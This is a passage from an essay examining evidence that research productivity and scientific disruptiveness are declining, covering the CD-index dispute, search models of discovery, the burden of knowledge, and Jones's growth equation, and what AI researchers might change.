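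They have two better defences. One is that the link between patents and firm growth has been stable. If patents had become trivial, firms that won more of them should have stopped growing faster than others, but they continued to do so. This is good evidence against a collapse in patent quality, although firms doing well for other reasons may also file more patents.

The other is a check on "breakthrough" patents, the top 5% since 1836 by how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then dropped, but still finished above their starting level. However, the measure subtracts each year's average score, so it would not show a decline in originality that affected all patents at once.

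The surge suggests how both sides could be partly right. A new field may produce a burst of ideas and then mature, as Bloom and colleagues found for individual products, while newer fields keep invention going overall. Fort and colleagues see signs that breakthroughs had begun to increase again by the end of their data. They also acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and could be getting scarcer.

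 Even so, anyone who infers from slow growth that invention has slowed now has to explain why patenting has held up.

### Are markets to blame?

One possible cause of the missing growth is that market share is shifting to more productive firms less often. An economy's productivity depends on how productive its firms are and on each firm's share of the market. Suppose two firms share a market equally and have productivity scores of 100 and 200. The average is 150. If the more productive firm expands to three quarters of the market, the average rises to 175, although nobody has invented anything. Fewer shifts of this kind would therefore slow growth even if invention continued at the same pace.

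Asterisk sets out the evidence that this has happened. Using Census data, Decker and colleagues found in 2017 that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share at the expense of more productive ones. Akcigit and Ates compared several possible causes of the wider loss of business dynamism, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. In their model, almost all of the decline came from lagging firms becoming less likely to catch up with the leaders. The reason for this is less clear. Dominant firms may be keeping rivals from using their ideas, or they may be protected by regulation.

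According to Asterisk, the first version of Fort and colleagues' paper found that the average patent adds less to a listed firm's stock-market value than it used to. Asterisk interprets this as a sign that markets reward good technology less, but it could equally be a sign that the average patent contains a smaller idea.

The market explanation probably accounts for some of the recent slowdown, but it cannot account for most of the measured fall in research productivity, much of which happened before the 1980s. Market shares also have little to do with how many researchers it takes to double the density of a chip, or how many clinical trials it takes to save a year of life. If the average firm's productivity grew only as fast as before while research spending tripled, growth per unit of research fell inside firms as well.

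### What each reading implies for the pace of invention

If Bloom and colleagues are right that ideas themselves are getting harder to find, invention and economic growth should both slow once research effort stops growing.

If growth is additive, as Philippon argues, the slowdown would be gentler than it looks in percentage terms. If a constant research staff could keep adding equal steps, technology would change as much each year as it does now, while the growth rate gradually fell towards zero. Philippon points out that incomes would rise by increasing amounts, because better technology also leads firms to invest in more machines. But a growing research staff produced the equal steps of the past, so a constant one might well produce smaller steps.

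On Alston and Pardey's account, growth could stop while invention continued. Wheat breeders would still release new varieties every year to stay ahead of pests and diseases, but yields would no longer rise. A government that saw flat output could wrongly conclude that invention had stopped.

Fort and colleagues' interpretation is the least helpful to the brake argument. If invention has kept its pace and markets are holding growth back, slow growth isn't evidence that technological change has slowed. The brake also wouldn't be natural, since a government could release it by reforming the markets. And inventions that threaten a regime may not need a market. An army can adopt a new weapon, and dissidents can use a new way to communicate, without much effect on TFP.

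The difference also affects what AI could do. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that if low output per researcher is the main constraint, the remedy is to add researchers, which AI might supply in great numbers. If the constraint lies between invention and use, those researchers could produce many more inventions without much more growth. A regime would then have more new technology to cope with, but less of the extra wealth that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect to pay for its stability.

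## Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

Other researchers measure discovery using citations, the references that papers and patents make to earlier work, rather than growth figures. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) used citations to estimate how often new work replaces older work instead of building on it. They reported a steep decline, and according to The Economist, their findings came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches. Critics have since argued that errors in the data produced most of the decline.

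### The CD index

After Watson and Crick described DNA's double helix in 1953, biologists had little reason to go on citing Linus Pauling's rival triple helix. A discovery of this kind is disruptive. Other discoveries are consolidating, because they give people new reasons to use the older work. The consolidation-disruption index, or CD index, tries to tell the two apart by checking whether later work that cites a paper also cites that paper's own sources. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017. It is usually calculated from the citations of the first five years:

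CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its sources but not the paper.

Suppose there are five such later papers. Three cite the paper but none of its sources, one cites it together with one of its sources, and one cites only a source. The score is (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. Scores range from −1, if all five cite the paper together with its sources, to 1, if all five cite the paper but none of its sources.

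Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. The work in both papers won Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean that a discovery was unimportant. A paper can also score high with little attention from other scientists. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that three later papers can be enough to give a paper a score of 0.33.

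### A steep fall in the average

Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 in the commercial database Web of Science, and for 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They repeated the main analysis on four other collections with another 20 million papers.

The average score fell in every field. In the social sciences it fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and in the physical sciences from 0.36 to zero. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score for computing and communications patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06, and for drug and medical patents from 0.38 to 0.03. Most of the decline came early, and patent scores seemed to level off after 2000.

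Disruption scores also fell among papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and among 635 papers that won Nobel Prizes, which suggests that the decline is not only due to journals publishing more weak papers. Common verbs in paper titles also changed, from words such as "produce" and "determine" in 1950 to words such as "improve" and "enhance" by 2010.

Yet the number of papers with scores near the top of the disruption scale hardly changed, even though scientists published far more papers each year. The same was true of patents.

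### Papers that seem to have no sources

If a database is missing a paper's reference list, the formula can give the wrong score. In the example above, four later papers cite the paper. Without the list, nobody can tell that one of them also cites one of the paper's sources, so all four count towards F, while B and R are zero. The score rises from 0.4 to 4/4 = 1.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, but they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

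This test alone proves little, because removing every work with the top score would also make a real decline look smaller. For better evidence, Holst and colleagues drew random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and looked up the originals. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Records of this kind made up a smaller share of the data in later years, which would lower the average score even if science had not changed.

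*Nature* published their critique in August 2026 under a milder title, which claims only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, still said in Vrije Universiteit Brussel's announcement that almost the entire decline disappears. He added that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, object that the critics sampled papers from SciSciNet instead of Web of Science, because Web of Science is not open to everyone. Of the 48 sampled papers that also appear in Web of Science, 45 have their references properly recorded there. They also found that about a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could check were not research. The critics' data included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references to record.

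They then reanalyzed their original data using the critics' statistical adjustment for works without references. The average score still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They call this decline large because the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper scores 0.131.

But the field averages for papers had originally fallen by between 0.36 and 0.48, so less than a quarter of that decline remains. The adjustment also allows for changes in how scientists cite, so missing references may not explain all of the difference. The Nobel comparison also makes the original figures look doubtful, because by those figures the average physics or chemistry paper of 1945 was nearly three times as disruptive as the average Nobel-winning paper.

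### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, scores would tend to fall as papers cite more sources. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a statistics manual that 95 other later papers cite. R would rise from 1 to 96, and the score would drop from 0.4 to 2/100 = 0.02, although the paper's findings and influence would be the same.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this happens throughout science. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. F and B count only papers that cite the original paper, but R also grows with the length of that paper's reference list, so the score drifts towards zero as lists get longer. In their computer simulations in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), the distribution of scores stabilised once reference lists stopped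 growing.

They also compared ordinary articles in *PNAS* with the journal's longer, online-only format, and concluded that longer reference lists lower the score. They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, accounting for list length. Scores changed by less than 0.001 over time and rose slightly after 2005.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who include Park, Leahey and Funk, reply in their review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* that this period leaves out the steepest part of the decline. Petersen and colleagues also excluded papers with fewer than ten references, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work. Both points are fair, but the brake argument is about the future, so a flat trend in recent decades matters more than a steep fall after the Second World War.

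One remedy, suggested in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), is to ask only whether the score is positive, because R affects its size but never its sign. A 2025 study of 41 million papers, which Wu and colleagues summarise, found that the share with positive scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. This is better evidence of a decline than the averages are, but the length of reference lists can still affect the sign. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that later papers that cite it will also cite one of its references, and so count towards B instead of F.

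### Patents from before 1976

The patent data also have a gap, because the original study began with patents from 1976 and ignored references to older ones. A patent from 1980 mostly builds on patents from before 1976, so the study left out most of its sources and made it look more disruptive than it was. By 2005, far fewer references went back that far.

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, corrected for the missing citations. According to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, the correction lowered the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09. The corrected average then fell to 0.04 by 2005, a decline of more than half but a small one on a scale from −1 to 1. The number of strongly disruptive patents rose over the long term.

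### How much of the decline is left?

| Works | Period | Estimate by | Fall in average CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 1945–2010 | Park and colleagues, original | 0.48 |
| Papers, physical sciences | 1945–2010 | Park and colleagues, original | 0.36 |
| Papers, all fields | 1945–2010 | Park and colleagues, with the critics' adjustment | 0.082 |
| Papers, all fields | 1995–2015 | Petersen and colleagues | none (change under 0.001) |
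| Patents, drugs and medical | 1980–2010 | Park and colleagues, original | 0.35 |
| Patents, computing and communications | 1980–2010 | Park and colleagues, original | 0.24 |
| Patents, all fields | 1980–2010 | Park and colleagues, with the critics' adjustment | 0.155 |
| Patents, all fields | 1980–2005 | Macher and colleagues | 0.05 |

Disruption probably declined, but much less than the 2023 article reported. Yu and colleagues, whose study Park and colleagues cite in their reply, examined 114 million papers in three databases. They still found a decline after allowing for both missing references and citation inflation.

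Wu and colleagues list 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies apply similar indices to the same few databases and so share the same flaws, which makes their number weaker evidence than it seems. The most useful studies don't use citations. One analysed the wording of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others measured how often firms displace one another, or how much new car models differ from earlier ones. Missing references cannot affect these results, but firms may displace one another less often because markets have changed, even if invention has not.

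Wu and colleagues also found exceptions. Research on AI became more disruptive after 2014, and so did research on fetal surgery. These increases would be harder to explain if longer reference lists were the only cause of the decline.

No outside party has settled the dispute. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, do not take sides. They blame the impasse partly on the owners of Web of Science, who did not allow Park and colleagues to share the records.

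Even with a perfect database, it would still be unclear what the index measures. Larrègue and Gingras examined country figures from another 2026 study that used the index. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for around 56% of their papers, compared with 34% for India and 27% for China. The ten highest-scoring countries had about 2,600 authors each on average, while the ten lowest averaged about 40,000. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that scientists in small or poorly funded research systems cite differently, for instance by replacing international references with local ones.

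### A smaller share or a smaller number?

Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers one year, of which 100 are highly disruptive. Decades later they publish 10,000, and again 100 are highly disruptive. The share has fallen from 10% to 1%, but society has just as many disruptive discoveries to absorb as before. The brake argument holds only if the number of highly disruptive papers falls, but Park and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant.

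That count has the same flaws as the average. It includes some works only because a database is missing their references. Longer reference lists instead lower the count by pushing later papers below any fixed cut-off, so the true number may have risen, as Macher and colleagues found for patents.

A work's disruption score also doesn't always reflect its effect on society. Google's patent on ranking web pages scores only 0.16, too low for Park and colleagues to class it among the most disruptive works. Yet a government worried about new ways of spreading information would have had more reason to pay attention to it than to many patents that score 1.

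A constant number of breakthroughs from a growing body of research means that each researcher produces fewer, which fits what Bloom and colleagues found. If research stopped growing, the effect on breakthroughs would depend on the cause of this decline. If each breakthrough takes more work than the last, a fixed number of researchers would produce fewer and fewer, as the brake argument predicts. But Park and colleagues suggest that science may instead have a fixed "carrying capacity" for highly disruptive work. Scientists may only be able to abandon so many old ideas in a year, however many new ones are proposed. In that case, breakthroughs could continue at the same rate even if research stopped growing. We can't tell from the citation data which explanation is right, because the number of papers rose throughout the period.

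## Why would discoveries get harder?

People may have already made the easiest discoveries. Each generation of researchers may also have more to learn before it can add anything, and the institutions that pay for research may have got worse. These explanations could all be true at once, and a fall in output per researcher is consistent with each of them. But they differ in how long the decline would last and whether AI could reverse it.

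### Depletion as a search for records

Karnofsky compares research to mining, where the richest ore is taken first, leaving poorer ore behind. Economists have modeled this mathematically by treating research as a search. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, wanted to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, a researcher with an idea draws at random from the possible ways of making a product. Nobody adopts a method unless it beats the best one found so far, so most draws produce no progress.

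This alone makes discovery harder over time. Suppose researchers have tried n methods and now try one more. If the draws are independent and come from the same pool, any of the n + 1 methods is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the newest one sets a record is 1/(n + 1). The second draw has a chance of one in two, and the hundredth has a chance of one in a hundred. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records after n draws:

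1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ 0.577 + ln n

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. The formula gives about 7.5 records after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million, so the last 999,000 draws produce fewer records than the first thousand. Rainfall records follow the same rule as long as the climate stays the same, and Plus' *Outer space record* uses them to explain it.

Each doubling of the total number of draws adds about 0.7 records, whether the total goes from a hundred to two hundred or from one million to two million. A laboratory that makes 100 draws a year doubles its total between year 10 and year 20, but the next doubling takes until year 40 and the one after that until year 80. Its records come further apart even though its staff are as able as ever. To keep finding records at a steady pace, the laboratory would have to keep multiplying its staff. In *A Model of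 Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an early version of the same work, Kortum (1994) derives this result for a whole economy, where research has to keep growing just to produce a constant flow of patents.

### How large each record is

The pool's contents affect the size of the records but not their number. Record size depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly results become rarer as they get better. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) works out how fast the best result improves for various tails. The table compares four pools.

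| Pool of possible results | Each new record, on average | Best result as draws go from a thousand to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all results up to a ceiling are equally likely | Closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling | From 99.9% to 99.9999% of the ceiling |
| Normal, with mean 100 and standard deviation 15 | Adds a slowly shrinking amount | From about 149 to about 173 |
| Exponential: each further step up makes a result rarer by the same factor | Adds the same amount | From 7.5 to 14.4 times the average draw |
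| Pareto: a result twice as good is four times as rare | Adds the same percentage | Rises about 32-fold |

Researchers drawing from the uniform pool soon have almost nothing left to gain, while those drawing from the Pareto pool can keep making large improvements, but each takes longer to find. In the Pareto pool, each doubling of technology takes four times as many draws as the one before, as assumed in the earlier example of the country with 4,000 researchers.

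Kortum shows that each new record improves on the last by a constant percentage, on average, only if the distribution of ideas has a Pareto tail. A growing research staff then produces exponential growth. With an exponential tail, the same growing staff would produce equal steps, like the straight line that Philippon fitted to American TFP. This could reconcile Philippon's line with the large rise in research effort. In this model, a constant staff would produce ever smaller steps.

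It is hard to tell which tail the real world has. Most of the estimates available to Kortum in 1994 implied that a thousandfold increase in cumulative research would at most double productivity. But if they were right, industrial research would account for only 10–20% of actual productivity growth. Either most growth came from other sources or the estimates were too low.

Patent counts are evidence against Kortum's version. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a constant flow of records. In 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received slightly more. Jones calculates that growth should have risen about eightfold if each patent were still the same percentage improvement. He concludes that new ideas are probably small and increasingly numerous, as they would be if the tail were thinner and the number of draws grew very fast.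 Changes in patent law since 1980 may explain part of the increase, but breakthrough patents have also multiplied, even outside computing and electronics.

### Does the pool stay the same?

The record rule assumes that researchers always draw from the same pool. A new instrument can change the pool, as the microscope did by revealing things too small for the naked eye. Kortum leaves such effects out to keep the model simple, but notes that a research success could improve the prospects of later searches. If this happened often enough, discovery would not get harder, but the fall in the national figures suggests that it hasn't happened often enough.

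The psychologist Adam Mastroianni doubts that earlier discoveries were easy. In *Ideas aren’t getting harder to find and anyone who tells you otherwise* (2022), he points out that germ theory and randomised trials look obvious only in hindsight, since people took thousands of years to think of them. New ideas always seem hard to find, so people in any period would feel that they had just missed the easy ones. Several physicists of the 1890s thought that little remained except to measure constants to another decimal place, and in 1873 a leading surgeon wrote that surgery had nearly reached its final limits.

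These examples are a good reason to distrust the feeling that ideas are running out. They are much weaker evidence against the measurements, because hindsight doesn't change how many people it takes to double the density of a chip. The physicists were also wrong to expect discovery to end, since depletion only makes it harder. Relativity and quantum theory were still to come, but physicists looking for new particles now need accelerators many kilometres long.

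Russell Funk, who worked on the disruption study with Park and Leahey, raised another difficulty in a Marketplace interview, *Disruptive advancements in science are slowing, new report shows* (2023). Disruption had fallen in nearly every field, which Funk found surprising if the cause was low-hanging fruit, since old fields might be expected to run out of easy discoveries before young ones. But in the search model, records per researcher fall at the same rate in any two fields whose research grows equally fast, however rich their pools are. Faulty citation data would also produce a decline across all fields.

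### The burden of knowledge

Even if there were as much left to discover as ever, researchers might need longer to prepare to look for it. The economist Benjamin Jones set out this idea in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Because knowledge accumulates and everyone is born without any, each generation of researchers must train for longer or master a narrower field, and people with narrow expertise need colleagues who know the rest.

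In American patent records from the late twentieth century, Benjamin Jones found that each decade the age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years and team size by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields. Specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields with more accumulated knowledge, as the theory predicts. In a companion article, *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones reports that prominent innovators now start later and do not make up for it by producing more after early middle age. The loss is greater if raw ability peaks in youth.

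A rough calculation suggests that later first inventions and larger teams explain only a small part of the decline. At 0.6 years per decade, the first invention is delayed by about four years over seven decades. Even if the true delay were eight years, out of forty productive ones, each researcher would lose a fifth of their output. If teams also grew by 17% per decade, a project that once needed one person would need three. Together, these changes would reduce output per researcher a little less than fourfold, even assuming that a team of three achieves no more than a lone inventor used to. Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold fall for the American economy. Specialisation may do harm that the calculation misses, if nobody knows enough to notice a link between two distant fields, but that harm would have to be very large to explain the rest of the fall.

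Ritter (2026) also argues, in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, that the number of people doing research has grown a great deal, even after discounting for the extra years they spend in education.

The burden also grows only if new knowledge adds to the old. *Against the burden of knowledge* argues that it often replaces the old. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and explained the planets' apparent backward turns with loops upon loops. An astronomer had to spend much of a lifetime on this system to improve it. Once astronomers put the Sun at the centre and replaced circular orbits with ellipses, their students no longer needed to learn the loops.

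A reader of the essay replied that whoever proposes a new model must also know the old one, to explain why the new one is better. Copernicus, for example, knew Ptolemy's astronomy thoroughly and even kept some of its epicycles. Later students were the ones who benefited, so a revolution of this kind may reduce how much the next generation has to learn without helping the people who bring it about.

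Old technology seems to remain in use for a very long time. According to work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that Charles Jones cites, more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. But an inventor can use a technology without learning how it works. For example, someone who writes software can buy a computer and needs no training in how to make chips.

*Against the burden of knowledge* instead attributes the rising ages and larger teams to universities and their funders, which it says increasingly favour established scientists and labour-intensive, incremental work. This may well be true of academics, but it is a less convincing explanation for inventors with patents, many of whom work for companies and never apply for a grant.

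### Funders and careers

The institutional explanation is that the need for funding pushes researchers toward safe projects. A committee with limited money tends to prefer proposals whose results it can foresee, and applicants learn to write such proposals. If it also prefers people with a record of success, younger researchers wait longer for their own grants. Universities that judge scientists by their citations also encourage them to work on topics that many others already study, because those topics are safer.

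*New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty 2026) finds problems of this kind even at the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government agency with a reputation for funding basic science well. They include excessive competition among researchers, a preference for overly conservative projects and too much bureaucracy. Faherty considers many reforms plausible but thinks nobody can yet judge most of them, or say how much damage the present system does, because there is no rigorous and widely accepted way to measure the quality of scientific output.

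The debate over whether depletion or institutional decline explains the slowdown has become political. Ritter writes that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy appears to blame federal funding agencies and universities, whereas many economists think that discoveries themselves have become harder. Others deny that there is a slowdown or blame the markets that turn inventions into products. Ritter adds that Bloom and colleagues, despite their title, mainly show that science has slowed, which leaves the cause open. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* accepts the decline but, as its title indicates, disputes that it has to continue.

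Bad institutions are unlikely to be the main cause. To explain a 41-fold fall on their own, they would have to waste about 98% of the effort that would have been productive in the 1930s. The timing doesn't fit either, because research productivity had already fallen about fivefold by the 1960s, when the NSF, founded in 1950, was still young. Productivity also fell steeply in chip firms and seed companies, which lose their own money if they fund the wrong projects. But these firms rely on academic science, so some of the harm from bad institutions could reach them indirectly.

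High returns on public research are also evidence against waste on that scale. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal non-defence research adds roughly $2 to $5 to economic output over three decades. This doesn't rule out a large decline, since returns may once have been even higher.

### What AI could relieve

AI bears most directly on the burden of knowledge, which exists because people die and their children have to start again. Developers can train a model once and then run as many copies as they have computers for, each of which knows something about every field. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) builds this into a model of corporate research, where AI helps most with projects that connect distant fields. For now, people have to judge the results. According to studies the paper reviews, AI speeds up drug discovery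 most at firms whose experts can weed out its false positives.

Removing the burden would bring only a one-time gain, though. Suppose AI removed all of it and so raised output per researcher fourfold, slightly more than the rough calculation allows. If research productivity kept halving every 13 years, the long-run American rate, the decline would cancel that gain in 26 years. Any further gain from AI would have to come from the number of AI researchers or from how much better they are than people.

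AI does not automatically make research bolder. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a firm chooses between ambitious projects and small, safe ones. AI makes ambitious projects easier, but it also helps rivals replace the firm's product sooner, which cuts short the profits from a big success. Under some conditions, firms at first respond to automation by choosing more ambitious projects, but return to small improvements once AI does enough of the work. AI researchers could therefore be as cautious as human ones unless the incentives change.

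Institutional decline is a poor foundation for the brake argument because a government that wanted more discoveries could reform its funding agencies. Leaving the agencies as they were in order to slow discovery would be a mild form of deliberate stagnation, and it would fail if anyone outside the government's control organised research better.

Depletion is different because neither reform nor AI can put back the discoveries already made. AI can still search faster and less blindly than the researchers in Kortum's model, for instance by ranking candidate molecules so that laboratories test only the most promising. But if the pool stays the same, multiplying the total number of random draws by ten adds only about 2.3 records, whether researchers have already made a thousand draws or a million.

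## Does falling research productivity bring progress to a halt?

Depletion makes each discovery take more research effort than the last, but a society can keep making discoveries as long as its total research effort keeps growing. The outcome depends on how fast discovery gets harder and how fast effort grows, and economists combine these two rates in one short equation.

### From Romer's equation to Jones's

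Romer's model of 1990 makes growth proportional to research effort:

growth rate of A = c × S

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP, and S is research effort. The term c is research productivity, which this model holds constant, so four times as many researchers always produce four times the growth.

American growth did not rise like this when research effort multiplied, so in 1995 Charles Jones added a term:

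growth rate of A = c × S × A^(−β)

The new symbol β (beta) is the difficulty exponent. A^(−β) means 1 divided by A to the power β, so the same researchers produce less growth as technology advances. If β is 0, the new term equals 1 and the equation is the same as Romer's. If β is 1, a country with twice the technology needs twice the researchers to grow at the same rate. If β is 2, it needs four times as many, as in the earlier example of the country with 4,000 researchers, and if β is 3, eight times as many.

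Suppose that β is 3 and that research effort grows by 3% a year. If technology grows by 1% a year, A³ grows by 3% a year, as fast as effort, so the growth rate stays at 1%. If technology grew by 2% a year, A³ would grow by 6%, faster than effort, and technology growth would slow until it reached 1%. If technology grew by less than 1%, A³ would grow more slowly than effort, and technology growth would speed up. In general, when effort grows at rate n, technology ends up growing at rate n/β.

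Falling research productivity does not by itself cause stagnation. It lowers the growth rate that a given expansion of research can sustain, but growth stays exponential as long as the expansion continues. Discoveries were presumably getting harder in the nineteenth century too, when growth was speeding up.

If people do the research, though, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population in the long run. With β at 3 and a population growing by 1% a year, technology would grow by about 0.3% a year. Jones's breakdown of American growth gives a similar figure. According to *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, about 1.7 points of the 2% annual rate came from temporary sources, such as rising education, which leaves 0.3 points.

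### How large is β?

Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the American economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, so β is more than 3 (3.4 in their working paper).

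Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have a much lower β. Each doubling of chip density took only about 15% more researchers than the last, but the industry achieved more than twenty doublings. In the economy as a whole, a β of 3.4 means that each doubling takes more than ten times the effort of the one before. Chip firms expanded their research so quickly because demand for better chips was growing so fast, and that expansion pushed their research productivity down.

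Crops have some of the highest values of β. It is 7.2 for corn and 6.8 for wheat when only research on the plants themselves is counted. For cotton, with crop protection research included, it is −0.9, which would mean that discovery got easier.

Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, sums up the published estimates as a β of about 3. The usual adjustment for researchers who duplicate one another's work lowers β to about 2.

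Any error in the measured decline also affects the estimate of β. If slow markets caused part of the slowdown, as Fort and colleagues suggest, these calculations wrongly attribute that part to discovery getting harder, and their estimate of β is too high. The rough match between n/β and past American growth is not evidence for the model, because β was estimated from the same figures.

### A research staff that stops growing

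The third premise of the brake argument was that research effort can't grow forever. Once S is constant, a few lines of algebra give the whole future path of technology.

1. The growth rate of A is its yearly increase divided by A. Multiplying Jones's equation by A therefore gives the yearly increase, c × S × A^(1−β).
2. Multiply both sides by β × A^(β−1). The right-hand side becomes β × c × S, which no longer depends on A.
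3. By the ordinary rule for differentiating a power, the left-hand side is now the yearly increase in A^β. So A^β rises by the same amount every year, even though A does not.
4. After t years, A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β × c × S × t, where A(0) is today's technology and A(t) is technology t years from now.
5. Divide by A(0)^β. Today's growth rate, g, equals c × S × A(0)^(−β), so the right-hand side becomes 1 + βgt. Taking the root of both sides gives

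A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, study this family of curves. As β approaches 0, the curve becomes exponential growth. A β of 1 gives equal yearly steps, like Philippon's straight line, and as β becomes infinitely large, technology stops improving. For any finite β, the growth rate approaches zero but never reaches it, and technology eventually passes any given level, however high. Groth and colleagues complain that economists tend to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation, and they quote one who wrote that development "grinds to a halt" without enough growth in knowledge.

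Falling research productivity can bring progress very close to a halt. With a β of 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, 1 + βgt is 31 after a thousand years. Its cube root is 3.1, so technology is 3.1 times as advanced as at the start. After a million years, 1 + βgt is 30,001, and technology has grown 31-fold, or about five doublings. Constant growth of 1% a year would have produced about 14,400 doublings.

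The technology index takes 233 years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes eight times as long as the one before. By the end of the first thousand years, growth has fallen to 0.03% a year. The yearly gain in index points also shrinks, to about a tenth of its first-year size in the thousandth year and about a thousandth in the millionth.

The result depends heavily on β, as the table shows. Every row starts from growth of 1% a year and keeps research effort constant.

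| β | Where the value comes from | Growth in 1,000 years | Doublings in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Romer's assumption | 22,000-fold | 14,400 |
| 0.2 | Chip density | 243-fold | 55 |
| 1 | Equal yearly steps | 11-fold | 13 |
| 2 | Published estimates, adjusted for duplicated work | 4.6-fold | 7 |
| 3 | Published estimates, unadjusted | 3.1-fold | 5 |
| 7.2 | Corn, plant research only | 1.8-fold | 2 |

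Even the β for chips, the lowest positive value here, cuts 14,400 doublings to 55. Over a million years, whether β is above zero matters much more than whether it is 2 or 3.

Groth and colleagues also fitted the curve to income per person in rich countries after the Second World War. It fitted very well, with values from 0.17 for Britain to 1.43 for Germany. The fits show only that fading growth of this shape reasonably describes some real economies. The values don't measure how hard discovery is, because research effort was rising throughout the period and Germany was recovering from the war.

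A society might also choose to shrink its research staff. As growth slows, each researcher adds less and could instead be making goods that people want now. Groth and colleagues work out the best plan for a society that has a constant population and gives less weight to future welfare simply because it comes later. Under that plan, research eventually ends and everyone works in production. Only a society that cares about the distant future as much as the present keeps looking for discoveries. So impatience could stop progress completely, even though depletion alone does not.

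### A thousand times the researchers

Suppose that research effort instead rises a thousandfold overnight and stays there. Growth jumps from 1% to 1,000% a year, and the formula becomes (1 + 30t)^(1/3). After one year, technology is 3.1 times as advanced as at the start, which would have taken a thousand years at the original level of effort. But after a million years, technology has doubled only about 8.3 times, compared with 5.0 times at the original level.

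| Doubling | Finished, with constant effort | Finished, with a thousand times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 233 years | 85 days |
| Second | 2,100 years | 2.1 years |
| Third | 17,000 years | 17 years |
| Fourth | 136,500 years | 137 years |
| Fifth | 1.09 million years | 1,090 years |
| Sixth | 8.7 million years | 8,700 years |
| Seventh | 70 million years | 70,000 years |
| Eighth | 559 million years | 559,000 years |

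The gain is so small because progress in this model depends only on total effort, the number of researchers multiplied by the years they work. A thousand people working for one year get exactly as far as one person working for a thousand years, so in a million years the larger staff reaches the point that the smaller staff would reach in a billion. Each doubling takes eight times as much work as the last, so a thousand times the work adds only about 3.3 doublings. Each further tenfold increase in effort would add about 1.1.

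The third column also shows how uneven progress would be. Society would have to absorb two doublings of technology in little more than two years, then wait fifteen years for the third and well over a century for the fourth. If the extra researchers stopped work after the first year, growth would immediately fall to 0.03% a year, because the burst would have used up the discoveries that the original staff would otherwise have made over the next thousand years.

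Real research would not speed up this much. A thousand times as many people would duplicate a good deal of work. After the usual adjustment for this, they would get about 178 times as much done as the original staff, so a thousand years of work would take them between five and six years. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time, such as waiting for a crop to ripen or following patients for a decade. These delays would lengthen the burst but would make little difference to the level of technology after a million years.

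Keeping growth at 1% a year would instead require effort to rise by 3% a year indefinitely. That is a tenfold increase every 77 years and about a ten-trillion-fold increase in a thousand years.

### When there are fewer people each year

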